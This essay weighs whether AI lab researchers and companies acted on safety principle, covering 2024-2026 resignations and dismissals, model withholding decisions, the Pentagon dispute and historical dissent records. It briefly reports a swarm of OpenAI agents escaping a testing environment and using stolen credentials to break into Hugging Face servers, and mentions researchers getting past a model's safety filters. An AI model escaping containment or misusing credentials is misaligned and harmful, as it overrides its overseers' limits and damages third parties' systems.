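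In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. That is a fair complaint, but the signatories would also be expected to give few details if the agreements worked as they described. OpenAI replied, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline". If staff used the hotline, OpenAI has dated records of their objections. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that they had filed a complaint calling OpenAI's restrictive agreements illegal.

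### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote on X about unsafe development practices and people underestimating what AI can do. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither company was acting responsibly.

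Companies usually answer such statements with reassurance. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, instead replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he thought current models posed little danger. A senior employee has no obvious reason to say this about his employer, unless a reputation for candour benefits him or Anthropic, which it may.

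Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's warning but is weak evidence of why Coxon left. If Hubinger could hold much the same view in public and keep his job, that view alone doesn't explain Coxon's resignation. Coxon must have drawn a different conclusion about what to do, or had another reason to leave. Internal messages from before September might show him objecting to particular decisions. It would also help to know how much equity he gave up, if any.

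Jacob Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the Council's speaker had invited him while members were considering a package of AI bills. Repeating his warning there adds very little to the evidence about his motives. But a hearing lets other people question him, and new details about dates, meetings and names would be better evidence than the warning.

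David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's case should eventually be unusually easy to check, because his job was to produce documents. For now, outsiders can read only the reports that OpenAI approved and published, but the company presumably still has the drafts and the comments on them. If he wrote warnings that managers deleted, the drafts would strongly support his account. If the drafts are as reassuring as the published reports, that would suggest he either changed his mind late or left his objections out of the documents where they would have mattered most.

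### The dismissals of October 2026

The third case began with a security failure that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

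Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the inquiry and that the company had failed to release the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal also requested records. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, published by his office, mentions his concern that OpenAI had reportedly taken steps to limit independent accountability.

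At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the inquiry, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they had published a letter in their defence, it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026). It added that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune of a "pattern of misconduct", in Forlini's paraphrase, but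 would not say what any of the three had done.

The researchers' account is much more detailed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and answered the accusations they knew of:

- Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. The inquiry had no precedent, managers were still writing the rules for it as it went on, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood. On X he added that OpenAI's head of safety had told him, orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
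- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked again for the access to end.

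All three denied giving The Information the material for an article about OpenAI's new Astra model. They said the article had damaged their own work. They also mentioned a rumour about a leaked memo to the board, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

Later in October, reports described a more specific suspicion. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal, which they denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organization that had also assessed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set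 to delete automatically.

Setting messages to disappear is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many careful people who discuss security for a living would do it, as would a leaker. Sutskever took the same precaution with his memo against Altman. The setting also hurts the researchers if they are innocent, because the deleted messages might have cleared them.

### Weighing the two accounts

Both sides have reasons to shape the story. OpenAI wants to deter leaks, keep its customers' trust, and avoid admitting that it punished people for helping an outside investigator. The researchers need their reputations to find new work, and may have legal claims to protect. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to say little, such as protecting former staff's privacy and avoiding further disclosure of a leaked secret, so its vagueness is not a sign of guilt. But nobody can check its accusation if it doesn't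 say what the researchers did.

The details in the researchers' statements are somewhat more credible because OpenAI could easily have disproved false ones from its own records. Wang's admission that she opened the email adds less to her credibility than it seems to, because OpenAI had already told her that this was why it dismissed her. Like the courier caught with cocaine in his car, she had little to lose by admitting what the other side could prove.

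Korbak and Balesni's defence is also narrower than many of their supporters suppose, because they describe authorized work that senior people knew about, not defiance of OpenAI over safety. In a letter of 29 October, Casar and other House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Balesni was inferring his employer's motive, and he could be right if some leaders approved of the contacts with outsiders and others resented them.

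All three very likely cared about safety. They had worked on it for years, and before joining OpenAI they had started a cross-company paper about keeping models' reasoning readable, so their concern predates the quarrel. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI dismissed them because of that concern. It seems quite possible that they broke a rule many colleagues also broke, and that managers enforced it against them because they had become inconvenient.

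Certain records would go a long way towards deciding the matter:

1. The written policy on sensitive information, with the dates of any changes. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that managers were still making them up. Both can't be right about the same rule on the same day.
2. Korbak's messages to METR and the terms of METR's access. METR should have its own copies, so this evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI.
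3. The documents Balesni shared, next to the originals, and his messages to managers and board members about sharing them.
4. The log of the executive's mailbox, Wang's requests to the IT department, and her message to the executive. Their times would confirm or refute her account almost completely.
5. The file of the internal investigation, above all the date it began and what prompted it.
6. OpenAI's treatment of other people who did the same things. If they kept their jobs, the official reason looks like a pretext.

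Constantin reports that the House Democrats asked OpenAI for some of this information, giving it until 13 November to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

When the reason for a departure is unclear, readers may infer it from earlier disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said that he had written a memo criticizing its security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and then lost his job over a supposed leak that contained nothing secret. The blogger thezvi, who summarized his account in *OpenAI #8*, warned that it was only one side. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague,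 which she called "absolutely false".

Three such cases in under three years justify some suspicion. But a company with thousands of employees will dismiss some people for real misconduct, and a few of them will have raised safety concerns. Journalists mostly hear about those few. To tell whether objectors are dismissed more often, we would need to know how many people objected and kept their jobs.

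### Objecting and staying

People who object and stay usually leave no public record of it, and confidentiality keeps them from publishing the documents that would prove what they said. Staying is weak evidence against them, for the reasons that applied to the young physicists in Germany. But people who never objected can easily claim later that they did, because the same confidentiality makes a false claim hard to disprove.

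A specific claim is easier to test than a vague one. Suppose a researcher says they emailed a named executive in March, asked for two more weeks of testing and were refused. If a lawsuit or an official inquiry later opens the files, others can look for that email, whereas a claim to have "raised concerns" gives them almost nothing to check. Researchers can often give the date and the recipient without revealing any secrets.

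Casar and his colleagues, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the warning passes the timing test better than anything Coxon or Robinson has published, because the employees gave it before the disaster. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. An employer's account of its internal debates can therefore leave out the most important objections.

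A release delayed by a month, or a test that a company added late, can also support a claim of influence even when the discussion behind it is secret, though delays can have other causes. Some staff object publicly without leaving. Korbak and colleagues mention *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The signatures are dated and public, but each signatory took a fairly small risk because so many people signed.

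### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The three dismissed researchers published their letter the same day. They had more reason than most people to tell their colleagues to leave, but instead urged them "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

The case for leaving is that a safety team may help a company more than it restrains it. The team reassures customers and politicians, and its research makes products easier to sell. Fortune noted in 2024 that some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots had come from people working on the safety of future AGI. Those methods make chatbots less likely to help with weapons, but also more commercially valuable. People who leave can speak more freely, and a company that loses enough of them at once may have to slow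 down. Also, the two employees who gave the right warning about monitoring were inside OpenAI, and the break-in still happened.

Those who favour staying can reply that outsiders would have had less to work with if nobody had stayed. METR needed a technical contact inside OpenAI, and Korbak was that contact. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", and someone who has left will soon stop seeing them. Departures also change who remains. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers would object to a reckless release, and 20 of those 30 resign. If the company replaces those 20 with ordinary recruits, of whom 3 in 10 would object, it ends up with 16 objectors instead of 30. It would have even fewer if it avoided hiring people who seemed likely to complain.

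Researchers who stay may be able to influence a program from inside, but someone who wanted to keep an interesting, well-paid job would claim the same thing. Heisenberg told Jungk that only people who seem to go along with a dictatorship can really resist it, but there is little sign that he used his own position that way. A researcher who stays to exert influence should be able to name a decision they changed, or at least one they tried to change. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon deserves some weight because he expressed it while he was still employed and could have lost his job.

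Leaving has also become somewhat easier to explain by self-interest. By October 2026, someone who resigned over safety could expect press coverage, invitations to testify and the approval of a famous scientist. Kokotajlo had much less reason to expect any of this in April 2024, when he thought that refusing to sign would cost him most of what he owned. Leaving is therefore better evidence of principle in his case than it would be for someone who resigned after Bengio's call.

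### The cases against the tests

The table applies the tests to each person's claim that they acted for safety reasons. The last row applies them to OpenAI's claim that it dismissed the three researchers only for breaking its rules on information. "Unknown" means the answer depends on records that are not public.

| Case | Timing | Ability | Conduct | Cost | Independence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
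| Leike, 2024 | Partial pass. He gave his reasons within days of leaving; earlier objections unknown. | Pass. He could have stayed. | Pass. He continued the same research elsewhere. | Weak pass. He gave up a senior post but soon had another. | Partial pass. Fortune's sources agree, but may be colleagues. | Mixed. A better-supported job also explains the move. |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Partial pass. He acted before the exit terms became a scandal; earlier objections unknown. | Pass. He could have signed. | Pass. He refused to sign. | Strong pass. He expected to lose most of his wealth. | Partial pass. OpenAI's papers confirm the threat, not his motive. | Pass. Self-interest explains his refusal badly. |
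| Coxon, 2026 | Unknown before the day he resigned. | Pass. He could have stayed. | Mixed. He had worked for both companies he criticized. | Unknown. | Partial pass. Hubinger supports the warning, not the motive. | Unknown. |
| Robinson, 2026 | Unknown. | Pass. He could have stayed. | Unknown. The drafts of his reports would help. | Unknown. | Unknown. | Unknown. |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Pass for their concern about safety, which predates the dispute. | Mostly pass. Their jobs let them act on it. | Unknown. Their messages and OpenAI's logs would help. | Not shown. They did not choose to leave. | Unknown. METR's copies would help. | Unknown. |
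| Two OpenAI employees who gave warnings, 2026 | Pass, if the report is accurate. | Partial pass. They could warn but not decide. | Unknown after the warning. | Unknown. | Partial pass. A newspaper reported it, from sources who may have had a stake. | Unknown. |
| OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, 2026 | Unknown. The investigation file would show when the reason first appeared. | Unknown. It depends on whether a clear rule existed. | Unknown. It depends on how OpenAI treated others. | Weak. It drew criticism, which it may not have expected. | None so far. | Unknown. |

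## Have AI companies held back on principle?

A researcher who resigns could almost always have stayed, but it is harder to know what a company could have done. A company that says it withheld a model on principle may have lacked the computers to run it, or may have gained by waiting. The question is similar to whether the German physicists were unable or unwilling to build a bomb, but it is complicated by the fact that a company also advertises its product when it warns how powerful it is.

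### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing, often plausibly, for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI released a version about 8 percent of the size and also withheld the training data and training code.

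OpenAI gave its reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model on the day it announced the decision, so the claim passes the timing test. Nearly a year earlier, it had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. It could have released the model, which was already finished. It also kept its claim modest, admitting that some other researchers could reproduce the work and that it was not sure the decision was right.

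The competing account is that OpenAI wanted publicity. A model too dangerous to release makes a better news story than a somewhat improved text generator, and a month later OpenAI announced the for-profit subsidiary for which it needed investors. This gives OpenAI a motive, but a motive alone doesn't show that publicity was the aim. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, and not to Dario Amodei, whose research team built the model. That slightly favours the stated reason, because policy staff are paid to worry about misuse, though they are also paid to make the company's case in public. (Clark, too, later helped to found Anthropic.)

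People now usually call this a "staged release", a term OpenAI first used for it in a May update, when it published a model about a quarter of the full size and shared larger ones with selected partners. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revised stance. In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so presenting the February decision as the first step of a staged plan makes it look more deliberate than the record supports.

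By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full model that November. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the full model was dangerous, because the public had only the weaker versions. The replications show that OpenAI could delay the technology by months at most.

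OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so withholding it cost little. OpenAI also withheld its successor, GPT-3, but charged for access to it. When a company can keep a model secret either out of caution or to earn income, its secrecy is hardly evidence of its motives.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

In February 2026 Amodei said on an investor's podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He said Anthropic chose not to release it because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race". Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV notes that Claude came out in March 2023.

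Anthropic had told most of this story before the podcast, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023. It wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now releasing Claude, it wrote, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This earlier account makes the claim stronger on timing than the podcast alone would, since Amodei was speaking more than three years after the event.

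The public claim therefore came about a year after the decision. That was still after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic had a reason to explain why it was late to the market. A memo or board minutes from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence.

Anthropic could probably have released a chat assistant. In April 2022 its researchers published a paper on training one to be helpful and harmless, so they had a working system. It is less clear whether the company, then little more than a year old, could have served that system to millions of people.

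The claim that the decision was "very commercially expensive" is the weakest part, because it describes how the decision looked in 2026. The cost test depends on what Anthropic expected to lose, and in mid-2022 few people foresaw how popular chatbots would be. The response to ChatGPT surprised even OpenAI.

Claude's release in March 2023 also fits more than one motive. A company that wanted to avoid starting a race could reasonably release its model once rivals had caught up, since the release would no longer push them to go faster, but a company that had just seen a huge market appear would release it at the same time. Anthropic probably did hold Claude back, and safety was probably part of the reason, but no evidence from the time supports the idea that it knowingly gave up a fortune.

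### Mythos Preview: danger or computing cost?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, says this was "largely due to" the model's skill at cybersecurity. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that around 40 organizations would get access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

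An earlier record comes from draft blog posts about the model. Fortune learned in late March that Anthropic had accidentally left them in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic was already planning to give defenders a head start against a coming wave of AI-driven attacks. But The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes another passage from the drafts, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

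Anthropic wrote these drafts for publication, not as a private record. They are still useful because they predate any challenge to the decision and include a reason that Anthropic did not stress in April.

The danger from Mythos was real. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a computer remotely and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The 1,000 runs that found it and several other bugs cost $20,000 in computing. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no stake in Anthropic's reputation, reported in December 2026 that Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat its small test network, in April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The two announcements sounded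 alike, but in 2019 OpenAI was mostly predicting harm, while Anthropic could point to flaws that programmers then had to repair.

There is also evidence of a shortage of computing power, though most of it comes from parties with a stake in the matter. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors that computing limits might have affected the Mythos decision. OpenAI was defending its heavy spending on data centres at the time, and it took the suggestion from an outside analyst, Ben Thompson. The same report says Anthropic had struggled to keep its services online. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* says officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as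 quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That reply was about the 70 companies, though, and serving the general public takes far more computing power.

Anthropic probably limited access to the model both because it was short of computers and because it was worried about misuse. It chose partners that maintain important software and limited them by contract to cybersecurity work. Cost doesn't explain these terms well, because a company concerned only about a shortage of computers could have raised the price until demand matched supply, and would have had little reason to care what customers did with the model. But Anthropic also promised greater efficiency before a general release, which a company worried only about danger would not have needed to do.

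It is harder to say whether either obstacle would have been enough alone, because both shrank together. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Filters now detected risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. The price had also fallen by 60 percent, from $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for Mythos Preview to $10 (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, credited better safeguards for the release. The company had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, which gave it a further reason to have its best product on sale. We could infer more from the release date if the filters had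 been ready in April while the model was still expensive, or if the price had fallen before the filters were ready.

Anthropic had at least stated its condition for wide release in advance. Willison, a programmer who found the security risks credible, quoted its April statement that it wanted people to be able to use such models widely once it had safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It is easier to hold a company to its word if it says beforehand what would change its mind than if it explains the change afterwards.

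It is less clear that the safeguards were good enough. Within days of the release, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that researchers had found a way past them. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the government imposed export restrictions, and that Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic objected that other models could do the same things, and many security experts thought the government had overreacted. The episode casts some doubt on Anthropic's confidence in June without undermining the worries it had in April.

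By September Anthropic was selling an updated model, Fable 5.1, to the public, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. The company had also made its filters less intrusive and expected them to intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This could be a concession to customers, who had complained about refusals. It could equally be better engineering, since Penn had said at the launch that false alarms should decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). To tell which, we would need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new filters each missed.

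### Google and Project Maven

Companies have also refused work for the armed forces. In 2017 Google accepted a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's role became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

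At the end of May, The New York Times published emails from September 2017 in which executives discussed how to announce the contract. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared that journalists would use the idea of AI weapons to damage Google. After the leak, Li said it was deeply against her principles to work on any project she thought was meant to weaponize AI.

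Li's emails and her later statement don't strictly conflict. Google maintained that its work on Maven was not for offensive use, and Li may have believed that and still expected bad headlines. But she wrote the emails before the protest and made the statement after it began, and in the leaked passages she was worried about the company's image. That worry is weak evidence about her conscience, because people discussing a press release naturally focus on publicity.

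Google told its staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. On 7 June Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, though it would continue to work with the military in other ways.

The employees' claim to have objected on principle does well on the tests. They put their reasons in writing while Google was still doing the work, and those who resigned gave up good jobs. Google's claim is much weaker. It took the contract, did not publicize it, and announced its principles only after its staff protested. Fear of losing engineers explains the decision at least as well as a change of conviction.

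A rule that a company adopts under pressure can still restrain it. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. If Google could not have won the whole contract anyway, it gave up little by following its principles. Laue's letter of August 1945 had also combined a principled reason with a practical one.

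In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. One can hold that view sincerely, but countries were already competing over military AI when Google made the pledges.

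### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract that both sides wanted. The military was already using Claude in classified work. Anthropic asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions beyond those already in law. In late February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop the request. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that Axios says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

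The government argued that a supplier should not be able to decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's chief executive was "an ideological lunatic who shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". The argument is serious because elected governments are accountable for wars in a way that software companies are not, and a military that relies on a model has reason to worry if the company that made it can change what the model will do.

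The courts have split over the designation. In March a federal judge in California halted it, as MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reported. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the California court found in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions can coexist because the designations rest on different laws, and neither depended on whether Anthropic was sincere.

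The government's stated reason deserves the same tests as Anthropic's, and the government's conduct fits it poorly. According to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, the military relied heavily on AI models while bombing Iran, despite the dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. This makes retaliation more believable but doesn't prove bad faith, since a customer can distrust a supplier and still have no alternative.

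Anthropic's refusal passes several tests that its account of 2022 does not. The company gave its reasons publicly before the government acted, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It clearly had something to refuse, because the Pentagon was asking for it. The best witness is Hegseth, an opponent, who confirmed the refusal even though he had no more wish to flatter Anthropic than the KGB had to flatter Landau.

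The cost is harder to assess. In *An interview with Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that the designation would affect only "a small fraction of our business", but he said this after the government had acted, when he needed to reassure customers. Bloomberg's report in The Edge Singapore attributes some of the surge in demand for Anthropic's products to public support for its stand. When Amodei refused, though, he was under threat from the government and could not have known how many contractors would drop Claude or how much of the public would take his side. The expected cost was therefore probably larger than the actual one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors in October.

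None of this settles why Anthropic refused. It employs many researchers who might have left if it had agreed, and it markets itself as the careful AI company, so giving way would have harmed the company too. Its objection was also narrower than many supporters assume. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them. That objection is technical and could lapse as models improve. The objection to mass surveillance is closer to a moral one, though it covered only Americans.

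Drafts of the contract from before the dispute became public would help show whether Anthropic held back on principle. If it had insisted on the same two limits in private, concern for its reputation would be a much less likely explanation. It has at least kept to both limits through months of litigation, while, as Axios reported, the Pentagon was signing deals with other leading AI companies.

### The promise to pause

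Anthropic has been less consistent about a broader commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The headline of Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that Anthropic would race its rivals "rather than delay risky AI", is therefore slightly too simple.

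Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on. Rotblat gave much the same reason for joining the Manhattan Project, and it became believable when he left once the German threat had gone. Anthropic's reason is harder to test because the company faces several strong competitors and would itself judge whether it was ahead of them.

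Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos that same month, which makes the timing look suspicious, but there is no public evidence that the old policy would have stopped the model. In the System Card, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but said it was less confident than with any earlier model that Mythos was not dramatically speeding up AI research. It also stated in a footnote that the policy had not required it to withhold Mythos from the public. A critic could conclude that the policy missed a danger that Anthropic itself took seriously, while a defender could reply that the policy is meant to address catastrophes, not ordinary hacking, however damaging.

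Anthropic withheld Mythos by choice, which is somewhat better evidence of its motives than obedience to a rule would be. But it could also have reversed the decision the next day without breaking a promise. With no rule to compare the decision against, outsiders can check it only against the reasons Anthropic chose to give.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, was addressed to investors, who might not welcome expensive principles. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down on its own. The filing could reflect the company's real priorities, or it could be salesmanship, as the German physicists' wartime talk of explosives partly was.

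The prospectus does contain one specific claim of restraint. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a new model while it strengthened its defences against theft. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because companies can be sued for misleading investors. But it had a commercial reason to protect a model that would be expensive to train. Its records should show when it had planned to start and whether the chips were ready by then. If the chips arrived a month late anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting.

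## How can objections be recorded so that they can be checked?

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 31 July 1985 he wrote a memo warning about the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked hot gas and the shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Because the memo survives, people can confirm that he had warned about the seals without relying on his memory.

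### A memo about seals

Each joint had a main ring and a backup. Hot gas had damaged rings on earlier flights, and the company had kept flying while it looked for a fix. In the text on the Online Ethics Center's site, Boisjoly called this approach mistaken. In one nozzle joint, the main ring had never sealed and the gas had eroded the backup. If the same thing happened in a field joint, which connects two sections of the booster, he thought it was a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold, because the backup ring could not keep up with the widening gap. The result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". He also wrote that an unofficial team set up on 19 July to solve the problem had practically ceased to exist, and he wanted the company to give it official authority.

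The memo is easy to check because Boisjoly was specific. Its date puts the warning six months before the accident, so it passes the timing test. According to Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009), he addressed it to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and copied in four colleagues, so investigators knew whom to ask about it. He named a type of joint and a way it could fail, and an investigation could have proved him wrong about both. He also proposed an action, and others could see whether managers took it. In a notebook entry of 15 August, which he quotes on the Online Ethics Center's site, he recorded that the memo "finally got some response" and that an official team had met that afternoon.

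In the memo, Boisjoly asked for a team, not for an end to flights, and he did not mention cold weather, so it doesn't support everything people might now credit him with. His objection to launching in the cold came on 27 January 1986, when the forecast was for an overnight low of 18 °F (−8 °C). In *Telecon Meeting*, he recalls that engineers spent the day trying to persuade managers not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C). The evidence for that objection has to come from the people involved and the material they hurriedly prepared.

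Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until after the accident. The hearing record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) lists it as an exhibit for 14 February 1986, and Boisjoly read it aloud to the commission on 25 February. If Challenger had landed safely, the memo would probably have stayed in the company's files. Because Boisjoly disclosed it, colleagues shunned him and he had to leave the company.

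### How a formal channel works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a procedure for preserving objections even when nothing goes wrong. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Staff who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) set out the second procedure in a directive:

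1. The employee first talks to the managers responsible. Nobody has to keep a written record of these talks.
2. If that fails, the employee fills in a form describing the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it, and some alternatives. The form also asks whom the employee has already talked to, and roughly when.
3. A programme manager screens the form within about 10 working days and may try to broker an agreement. If that works, the employee withdraws the objection and management documents the outcome by email.
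4. Otherwise a panel, normally of three people, reviews the objection. The employee can suggest names for one seat, and people who helped to form the disputed position should stay off the panel if possible.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports to a senior manager. The manager doesn't have to follow its advice but must give reasons in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the head of staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners.
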